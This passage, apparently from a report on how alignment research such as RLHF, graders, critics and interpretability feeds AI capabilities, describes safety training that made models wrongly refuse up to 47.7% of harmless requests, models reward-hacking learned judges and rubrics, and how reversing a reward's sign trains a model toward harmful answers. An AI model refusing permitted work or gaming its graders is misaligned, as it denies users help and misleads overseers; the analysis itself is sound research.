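The finished model, R1, went through several more stages, ending with reinforcement learning that combined checkable rewards with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. During that last stage, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, but the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, barely changed (71.2% to 71.5%).

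These figures support the idea that preference training mostly affects usability, with two reservations. The stage used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, so the small gain in mathematics may have come from the checkable rewards. Also, a DeepSeek model rather than people judged the pairs for the helpfulness reward, using the prompt format of ArenaHard, another test on which R1 improved. Some of the improvement on that test may have come from training R1 to score well with a similar judge.

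### What safety training costs a reasoning model

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough study of the alignment tax. They found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced the loss more than the other remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained.

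The losses can be much larger in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They trained it by imitation, not RLHF, so their results are more about refusal data than human feedback. One set of examples put a short, fixed thought before each refusal, and the other put long reasoning there.

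Training on the short examples almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before it was trained to reason. The longer examples reduced accuracy less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. On another model, LIMO, the longer examples lowered the GPQA score by eight points, while harmful answers became slightly more common.

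Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment does not establish this, because it had no comparison group with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, and training on any narrow set of examples might have damaged the model's reasoning. Later research has also found ways to reduce the damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, so the brevity of Huang and colleagues' examples may not fully explain the damage.

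Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to stop safety training from weakening reasoning. At each training step, their method calculates one change to the parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. For example, if a model had two parameters, and reasoning improved in the direction (0, 1) and safety in the direction (1, −1), the method would replace the safety change with (1, 0), which does not affect reasoning. The guarantee that reasoning won't suffer holds exactly only for very small steps, but Sun and colleagues put a limit on the loss that larger steps can cause.

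The table shows average scores on each study's own tests, so the rows from different studies are not comparable.

| Study | Model and training | Ability before and after | Safety before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4% to 32.5% | Harmful answers: 60.4% to 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, reasoned refusals | 63.4% to 56.3% | Harmful answers: 60.4% to 30.8% |
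| Sun and colleagues | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 45.9 to 47.4 | Safety score: 31.0 to 82.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter model | 65.5 to 64.8 | Safety score: 44.0 to 92.8 |

Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the tax. Their average results come close to supporting this, but some individual results do not. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one programming test, and a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU. The training also included mathematics and programming problems that the original models did not get, which could hide a loss caused by the safety training.

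A larger drawback was that the training made the smaller models refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested them on harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The original model wrongly refused 4.7% of these, while the version whose safety scores match the main results refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this only to 22.3%. Mathematics tests cannot detect this problem because they give a model no reason to refuse.

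### Whether the tax can be negative

Some alignment researchers hope for techniques with a negative alignment tax, because companies would adopt them without any law or pressure. Ouyang and colleagues similarly warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and presented RLHF as a low-tax method. Measured by people's preferences, the tax was strongly negative.

But RLHF has at least two aims, helpfulness and avoiding harm, and the benefit to customers may come almost entirely from the first. Critics of the negative-tax argument suggest imagining raters who reward only helpfulness and ignore harm. The resulting model would probably be at least as capable, and some customers would like it better.

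The way InstructGPT was trained strengthens this objection. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request might cause harm, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The best-known example of a negative tax therefore comes from a model that was not trained primarily to avoid harm. In the studies of reasoning models, where refusing harmful requests was the main aim, the trained models reasoned worse, wrongly refused more requests, or both.

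It is fair to conclude that teaching a model what people want can improve its capabilities enough to offset any loss, while teaching it to refuse requests usually makes it somewhat less capable. Funders should ask for these two effects to be reported separately. Sun and colleagues' definition of the tax would not help, because it counts any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero.

### How much sooner RLHF arrived

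Christiano published a defence of the early work on RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched. He accepts that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable but gives several reasons to think that it sped up AI development only slightly.

Christiano argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at the time, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious faults. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody was more certain to develop it. Slowing progress by keeping AI hard to use could backfire, in his view, because people would underestimate what models could do and then catch up abruptly.

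Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He compared ChatGPT's effect to $10 billion of extra investment and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He argued that if RLHF had been inevitable, some other laboratory should have built it in the years between the two releases. Only Anthropic had, and many of its staff came from OpenAI.

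Habryka's account leaves out some important changes. The underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3, as Christiano pointed out, and ChatGPT was free and built for conversation. DeepMind, Google DeepMind's predecessor, also published a dialogue agent trained on human judgements in September 2022, so Anthropic was not the only other laboratory doing this work. But Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model team, was one of the DeepMind paper's authors, which makes it weak evidence that RLHF would have appeared without the original group.

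The claim that imitation works nearly as well is easier to test. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT model to the version trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. This is a clear advantage, but it doesn't show that customers would have rejected the weaker version. Christiano had seen comparisons of two later OpenAI models, one tuned on highly rated answers and the other trained with a reward model, and considered the difference real but modest. However, the simpler method still used human ratings to choose its examples, so the comparison didn't test training without human feedback.

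Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, released in February 2023, became notorious for hostile and erratic conversations. Habryka thought that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took its failure as evidence that imitation did not produce a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, where users planted pages to provoke it. One participant suggested that RLHF may add little to the quality of good answers but do much more to prevent terrible ones. That would explain why test scores differ so little, and preventing terrible answers would matter a great deal to a company worried about its reputation.

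### Converting investment into time

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they gave numerical estimates. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023, broadly defined, was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size and estimated that it would bring forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one to two weeks. He estimated less than a week if the increase lasted only one year.

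*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* does not include a formula for this, but a simple one shows how the numbers fit together:

weeks gained = 52 × *T* × *f* × *e*

*T* is how many years the extra investment lasts, *f* is the fractional increase in investment, and *e* is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1% of extra investment. If progress were proportional to investment, *e* would be 1, and a 2–5% increase for one year would gain 1.0 to 2.6 weeks. Christiano's estimate of less than a week therefore assumes diminishing returns. With an illustrative value of *e* = 0.3, one year gains 0.3 to 0.8 weeks and three years gain 0.9 to 2.3 weeks, which is close to Christiano's range.

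The estimate depends mostly on how sharply returns diminish and how long the extra money keeps coming. If ChatGPT permanently raised investment, or the first $10 billion attracted further investment, *T* or *f* would be larger. If it only led companies to spend money a few months earlier than they otherwise would have, the gain would be smaller. Christiano preferred to ask how much spending was brought forward, and by how long.

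The calculation also treats every dollar of AI investment as equally important, which Habryka disputed. Habryka guessed that money that followed ChatGPT counted three to five times as much as other AI investment, because it was more likely to go directly into building general AI. This raises the estimate from 1 to 2 weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's final estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than expected. Habryka also worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing laboratories and harder to regulate, a harm not included in the estimate.

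The counterfactual effects of several causes can add up to more than the total they produce. If two founders are both essential to a company, each one's counterfactual effect is the whole company. This weakens Christiano's initial objection that $10 billion of investment was far too much to credit to one product. Christiano at first thought that OpenAI's existence, GPT-3 and decisions at Google would all deserve similar credit, and that the total would exceed all the variation in investment. Christiano later noted that independent effects also do not simply add up. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

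These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF was responsible for half the effect, as Habryka thought, its share would be about half a week to a week on Christiano's numbers and 4 to 8 weeks on Habryka's. Christiano's better-known estimate of "a few days" is for his own contribution to RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that this had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and 0.3% of four years is about four days.

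These figures are all estimates, and both sides guessed the investment totals. Still, the arithmetic makes either extreme hard to defend. RLHF probably sped up AI progress at least a little, because it helped make a very popular product dependable. Speeding it up by years would require far more extra investment than even Habryka proposed, or returns that hardly diminish.

### What the early start achieved

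A delay of a few weeks might be acceptable if the early work brought large safety benefits. Christiano argues that researchers can't study the deeper failures of human feedback until they have a working version, and that more ambitious methods use the same parts. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge a difficult question. RLHF also fixed ordinary faults, such as invented facts and ignored instructions.

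However, the benefits to safety research came later than planned. Christiano had expected research on debate and on breaking hard tasks into easier ones to give interesting results with fairly small models, but it needed models about 100 times larger than he had thought. He called this the most convincing argument against the work's impact, because researchers could have studied other problems while waiting for others to develop RLHF. The early start therefore led to less safety research than its supporters had hoped, while its commercial benefits came quickly.

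It is easier to judge whether a project proposed today would happen without safety funding. Every major developer now trains on some form of preference feedback and has strong commercial reasons to improve it, so a safety funder adds little by paying for a chatbot that people like better. Christiano's narrower list of worthwhile projects includes preventing failures too rare to appear in the training data, getting correct answers where people can't easily check them, and fixing cases where a model apparently has the correct information but gives a different answer. Customers would rarely notice these failures, so outside money is more likely to make a difference.

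## Judging reward models and automated graders

When people can't easily check a model's answers, they need help judging them. Safety researchers have tried using other models to grade each step of an argument, apply written principles, or point out errors to a human rater. Each of these judges is a separate piece of software, so anyone who has one can use it to make other models more capable, whatever its original purpose.

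### Why a judge is easy to reuse

A reward model can score answers from any model, whatever the scores are for. A developer can use the same grader to pick the best of many answers, remove poor examples from training data, or supply rewards for training another model. The grader can be a network trained to score answers or an ordinary chat model with written instructions. Some researchers instead read scores from a model's activations.

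Using a judge to pick the best of several answers can make a model much more capable without further training. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes *N* independent attempts, at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 0.03 and *N* = 100, a perfect judge would raise the success rate from 3% to 95%, whereas taking the most common answer would probably fail. Real judges make mistakes, so they achieve only part of this gain.

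The parts can also come from different developers. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a DeepSeek model wrote three to five scoring criteria for each request, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged answers against them, and a smaller Qwen model learned from the scores. Withholding the judge doesn't fully prevent reuse, because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) showed, a language model trained on preferences is implicitly a reward model. Comparing how likely the model is to give an answer before and after training indicates how strongly the training favoured that answer.

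### Grading each step of a solution

A developer can reward a model for reaching the right final answer, called outcome supervision, or for each sound reasoning step, called process supervision. Safety researchers had reason to prefer process supervision because a model rewarded only for results may learn to get them through bad reasoning or by exploiting flaws in how answers are checked. If people approve each step, the reasoning should be easier to follow and trust.

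*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) tested which kind of feedback produces a better judge. A version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of hard school mathematics problems, and people labelled the steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Most of the solutions they were shown had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current judge, because these were the most useful for training it. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The final training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

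The resulting judge estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution, so one weak step can lower the score sharply. A ten-step solution with 0.98 for every step scores 0.82. If one step has a probability of 0.3 instead, the score falls to 0.25.

On 500 MATH problems held out of training, the solution the step judge ranked highest was correct 78.2% of the time. Lightman and colleagues also tested the judge on 234 questions from exams published after GPT-4's training data was collected. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the step judge was right 72.9% of the time, a judge trained on final answers 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%. The final-answer judge did worse than the vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, and beat it overall only because of the competition mathematics questions.

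The two judges were trained on different solutions, which makes this comparison imperfect. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of feedback differed. The step judge did better with every amount of data they tried.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" concludes that process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves both safety and ability. The paper's experiment shows only the gain in ability. It counted correct answers and never used the judge to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it could not show whether such training makes a model's reasoning more honest. For evidence on that, the paper cites a 2022 study of school arithmetic by Uesato and colleagues, in which process supervision and feedback on final answers alone produced similar numbers of right answers,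 but process supervision reduced the number that models reached by wrong reasoning.

Step grading also had the side effect of making the system much more capable. From these experiments, Davidson and colleagues estimated that it improved performance about as much as increasing training compute roughly 8 times. The judge also regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the model solved in only a few percent of attempts.

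Lightman and colleagues released their labels to encourage alignment research. Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to do without them. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue a solution many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer (*LeanPRM*, 2026). *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and uses them to train a judge that reads proofs written in ordinary language.

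These successors are cheaper, but Math-Shepherd loses much of the original safety argument because it scores each step by how often it leads to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of the step. Proof checking keeps more of the argument, since each step has to be valid, but it works only for problems that can be stated formally.

### From written principles to checklists

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot in two stages to be harmless without human labels identifying harmful answers. People supplied a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

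1. A model already trained to be helpful answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, usually several times. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose which answer in each pair fitted a principle better. These choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

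Human raters found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the earlier models often gave stock replies to sensitive questions. The training made the model safer, and the lack of evasion also made it more useful.

Automated grading works better when the grading model is more capable. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of answers and found that larger models were better at identifying the more helpful, honest or harmless one. When the models reasoned step by step first, the largest did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preferences. General progress in AI therefore improves automated grading, which gives some support to the view that alignment is a type of capability.

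Nothing in the procedure is specific to harm. A developer can replace the principles with a description of a good medical answer or a good research report. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, place constitutional AI at the start of a line of methods that now does exactly this. A constitution applies the same principles to every request, whereas a rubric is usually a checklist written for one request. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of item *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

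*r* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

For example, an answer that satisfies an essential item (weight 1.0) and an important one (0.7) but misses an optional one (0.3) scores 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. Checking a mathematics answer against the known result is equivalent to using a rubric with one item.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at the data company Scale AI. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 rubric items for each medical or scientific question, another OpenAI model judged the answers, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned from the rewards. In relative terms, the best version beat training on a single overall mark from the judge by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA's hardest questions.

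A further experiment shows where the medical gain came from.

| What the judge used to score answers in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| An overall mark | 23.9% |
| An overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |

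Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a checklist. When the judge already had a reference answer, adding the checklist improved results by only 4.2 points. Stronger models wrote the checklists for a weaker one, so part of the improvement may come from the stronger models' knowledge. In the main experiment, the same model judged answers in training and on HealthBench, which could favour models that had learned to produce answers it scores highly. GPQA's fixed answers largely avoid this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

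Training a model on rubric scores is cheap enough for almost anyone to try. *Autorubric* (2026) presents software for evaluating models with rubrics, then uses the scores as rewards to train a small model. Grading cost about $12 for the whole training run. The number of test answers that satisfied every rubric item rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the answers became a third shorter.

It's less clear how much of this depends on the safety work. Shan and Shao's survey groups methods by similarity, which isn't evidence that one caused the next. Gunjal and colleagues drew on benchmarks that already graded answers with rubrics, and teachers have long marked essays with checklists. Constitutional AI showed early on that a model's judgements could replace many human ones in training, but someone would very likely have tried this anyway, because human labels are expensive and models were getting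 better at judging.

### Critics and debaters that help people judge

A rater who can't find the error in a long program may reward a wrong answer. One remedy in scalable oversight is a critic, a model that points out possible errors for the rater to check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT at OpenAI and described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it themselves. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where at least one serious bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The rankings were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the critic, so the project meant to improve RLHF used RLHF throughout.

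Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The models also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did, though people working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times more pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on the inserted bugs. That is a very large compute-equivalent gain, but the estimate is a rough extrapolation and covers only one narrow skill.

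The critic was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The difference probably overstates how much the critiques helped people, because the critic also selected the answers they reviewed.

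McAleese and colleagues distinguish this work from self-correction, in which a model uses criticism to improve its own answers. They aimed to improve the human judge, not the underlying model. In practice the two goals are hard to separate, because the judge's ratings help train the next model. They assumed that better ratings would produce a better model but did not test this, because running the whole training process twice would have cost too much.

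Later use of the critic suggests that customers value it in its own right. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer at OpenAI that builds on CriticGPT. It can search a whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given only short extracts. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

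This reviewer also shows a limit to reuse. Trębacz and colleagues want it to comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) × time saved − time to check − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 minutes. At 25%, the average is 15 − 5 − 15 = −5 minutes, so the reviewer should not post the comment. A judge used for training can raise far more false alarms because no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues therefore advise against using one judge for both review and training, although the two jobs require much of the same skill.

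The reviewer is the same model that writes the code, so it might miss its own characteristic errors. This would weaken it as a safety measure but would not show up in sales figures. Programmers acted on 46% of its comments on code the model had written by itself, and 53% of those on human code. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains effective, but the figures cover only the problems it reported, not those it missed.

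Finding bugs is also dual use, since an attacker can exploit a flaw before its owner fixes it. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged this but did not think CriticGPT was good enough to change the balance between attackers and defenders. They were judging a 2024 model that worked on short extracts of code, and we can't assume the same of automated reviewers that explore and run entire programs.

Debate between models has remained more experimental. According to McAleese and colleagues, earlier experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In one of them, from 2024, judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. That is encouraging for oversight, but a persuasive model is also useful to propagandists, whose audience doesn't hear an equally able opponent point out the errors.

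### What reasoning models owe to this work

The best public evidence suggests that the rapid progress of reasoning models since late 2024 came mostly from automatic checking, although step grading, rubrics and critics also improve a model's reasoning or its output.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason using only automatic checks, such as comparing answers with known solutions and running code tests. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team avoided learned reward models for reasoning, whether they graded whole answers or single steps. The team had found that models learn to exploit these reward models in long training runs (reward hacking), and that retraining them is expensive. It tried grading single steps early in the project but, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), dropped this partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an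 intermediate step is correct.

The finished R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, which shows that a developer could reach that level without a learned judge of reasoning. Comparing an answer with a known result requires no safety research, and programmers were testing code long before alignment research existed.

R1-Zero's training method is partly based on RLHF. Its algorithm is a simplified form of one that developers widely used for RLHF, and it kept a weak version of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both belong to the general procedure for applying reinforcement learning to language models, which many people outside safety research also had reasons to develop.

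Lightman and colleagues hoped that developers would adopt process supervision because it performed better. It did outperform the outcome judge they compared it with, but large-scale automatic checking later proved cheaper and harder to exploit, and automatic checking doesn't reward any particular kind of reasoning. A negative alignment tax helps a technique spread only until a better alternative appears, and that alternative may lack the safety benefit.

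*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that models trained to judge each step of a solution typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard sets they learned from, and that chat models prompted to criticise each step do better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that a step judge only predicts whether a step is right, so a model can fool it, while a program can sometimes check the step exhaustively.

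Learned judges matter more where no program can check the answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a recent open-weight model, describes a typical arrangement. Tasks with definite answers have their own checkers. For other tasks, a reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference, and a judge grades research reports using a rubric. Even for tasks with definite answers, using a model as the checker in science and mathematics improved results by an average of 2.0% over a standard rule-based program, perhaps because a model can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

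The side effect of this safety work is therefore probably small in mathematics and programming, and larger in medicine, writing and research, where the quality of an answer depends on many things. Models can also train only so long before they start exploiting the judge, which limits the effect. In the *Autorubric* experiment, the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then fell. Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their model add empty reassurances to its answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". DeepSeek used its preference rewards only briefly for a similar reason.

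Models can exploit checklists as well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same patterns of exploitation on HealthBench as on its own medical rubrics, though they are weaker on HealthBench. It links the difference to the share of items that reward the absence of something bad, which is 22.5% on HealthBench and 8.6% in the study's own rubrics. A checklist that mostly rewards including things gives a model little reason to leave anything out.

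Making judges harder to exploit would improve both safety and capability, because developers could train for longer on tasks that no program can check. The case for safety funding is strongest for work on errors that both the judge and the customer would miss, such as a persuasive argument for a false conclusion.

### Reversing the reward

A judge that can recognise harmful answers well enough to discourage them can also be used to seek them out. The ideal result of RLHF weights each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), so reversing the sign of the reward makes the same training favour the answers the judge scores lowest.

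Suppose a model has three possible answers to a request, and the drift penalty has a strength of β = 0.5. A reward of 1 multiplies an answer's starting probability by e² ≈ 7.39, and a reward of −1 divides it by the same number. Dividing each result by the total then makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | After normal training | After training with the sign reversed |
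|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Evasive | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | −1 | 0.003 | 0.61 |

Normal training almost eliminates the harmful answer, while training on the reversed reward makes it the most likely of the three. The odds of the harmful answer against the helpful one are about 3,000 times higher with the reversed reward than with the normal one. A more discriminating judge, which scores the answers further apart, would make this difference larger. Reversing the reward can make a model likely to give harmful answers, but like ordinary RLHF, it doesn't directly supply knowledge the model lacks.

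*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that this once happened by accident. The team was training an early OpenAI language model on human ratings when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, and the combined effect was to keep the text fluent while pushing it towards whatever the raters liked least. Raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

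In the other well-known case, researchers reversed the scoring deliberately. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes an experiment that a drug-discovery company ran for a talk at an arms control conference. The company's software normally penalised toxicity in the molecules it proposed. Fabio Urbina and colleagues made it reward toxicity instead, and within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. They did not make any of the molecules. They wrote that in decades of work on human health they had never considered such misuse. Their recommendations included offering such models through an API, so that developers can control how people use them.

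The extent of the danger revealed by the case is disputed. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", noting that the world already has plenty of such weapons. A list of predicted molecules is also far from a weapon, since someone would have to make the molecules and confirm the predictions. Urbina and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by pointing out that companies that make chemicals to order face few checks. The case is stronger as evidence about safety filters, because the same component that kept the software's proposals safe also made the reversal possible.

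Only someone who can train the model, such as its developer or a holder of open weights with a suitable judge, can reverse a reward in this way. For many bad purposes, it is simpler to write new principles. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their method, Constitutional AI, makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, and so also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". They thought the first stage, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers, might be especially accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning.

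*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) extends this worry to future systems that surpass people at all intellectual work. It argues that many current alignment techniques, though not all possible ones, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because someone must be able to control such a system to carry out a plan with it. Judges built to follow any written standard seem to be among the clearer examples, since much of their appeal is that the standard is easy to change.

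Bai and colleagues also warned that, even when developers have good intentions, replacing human raters with a model means fewer people see what the system is doing before its release. Ziegler and colleagues' raters read the explicit text during training but had no way to stop the run. The researchers suggested letting any rater halt training, as Toyota lets any worker halt the production line by pulling a cord, but this works only if people are still reading the output.

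## Judging interpretability and steering

Reward models and critics evaluate an AI system's output. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network, hoping to find problems that may not show in its answers, such as a model behaving well only when it recognises a test. But understanding how a model works may also help people improve it. Engineers have tried to do this by designing new kinds of network, steering models, and training them on signals read from activations.

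### How probes and steering work

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. Researchers call the model's internal representation of a concept a feature, and have found features for topics, moods, the harmfulness of a request and the truth of a claim.

To build a probe, researchers record the activations *h* for texts that involve a concept and texts that don't. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

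*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The function σ is the one that turns a reward model's scores into probabilities. To steer the model, researchers add a vector *v* to the activations with a chosen strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A common choice for *v* is the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, *h* = (3, 1), and the probe has *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = −1. The score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so *p* is 73%. Steering with α = 2 and *v* = (0, 1) changes the activations to (3, 3), which lowers the score to −1 and *p* to 27%.

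A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so a high reading doesn't show that the concept affects the answer. Steering is a better test, because if moving the activations along a concept's direction reliably changes the model's behaviour, the model probably depends on that concept. Refusal ablation relies on the same principle.

Models can also represent something internally and still get it wrong in their answers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models tracked a concept they couldn't describe accurately. This gap explains much of the commercial interest in interpretability, because it suggests a model's answers could improve without the model learning anything new.

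### From induction heads to new architectures

The best-known case of interpretability research influencing capabilities began with induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that induction heads might explain most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models, but only correlational evidence in larger ones.

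Induction heads use attention, the transformer's mechanism for comparing each piece of text with everything before it. Attention takes a lot of computation because doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models need less computation because they process text in order and update a running summary, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at modelling language.

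In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests related to the Anthropic research to find out why. In the induction test, a model has to recall which symbol followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In the recall test, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and should answer "2".

| Two-layer model | Induction test | Recall test |
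|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs were poor at recalling what followed a particular event and at comparing distant parts of a text. They designed a layer, H3, to do both. In the recall example, one part of the layer detects that the previous symbol was "a" and passes the "2" to a second part, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the layer retrieves the stored "2" by multiplication.

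The new layer, H3, also did better than Gated State Spaces on real text. Fu and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for the next piece of text, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer of the same size. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers did better than the transformer, scoring 19.6.

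Nearly all of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer came from mixing the two kinds of layer, so interpretability deserves little of the credit. Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, and the new layer improved the score by 3.0 points by itself but by only 0.2 in the hybrid.

Interpretability was also only one of H3's sources. Its multiplications come from linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention needs, and much of its speed comes from separate engineering for graphics chips. The recall test is older than the research on induction heads. According to *Zoology* (2023), researchers were already testing neural networks on a very similar task in 2014, and interest in this kind of memory goes back to the 1960s. But the older designs did fairly well on the recall test and very badly on the newer induction test, which therefore exposed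 their weakness much more clearly.

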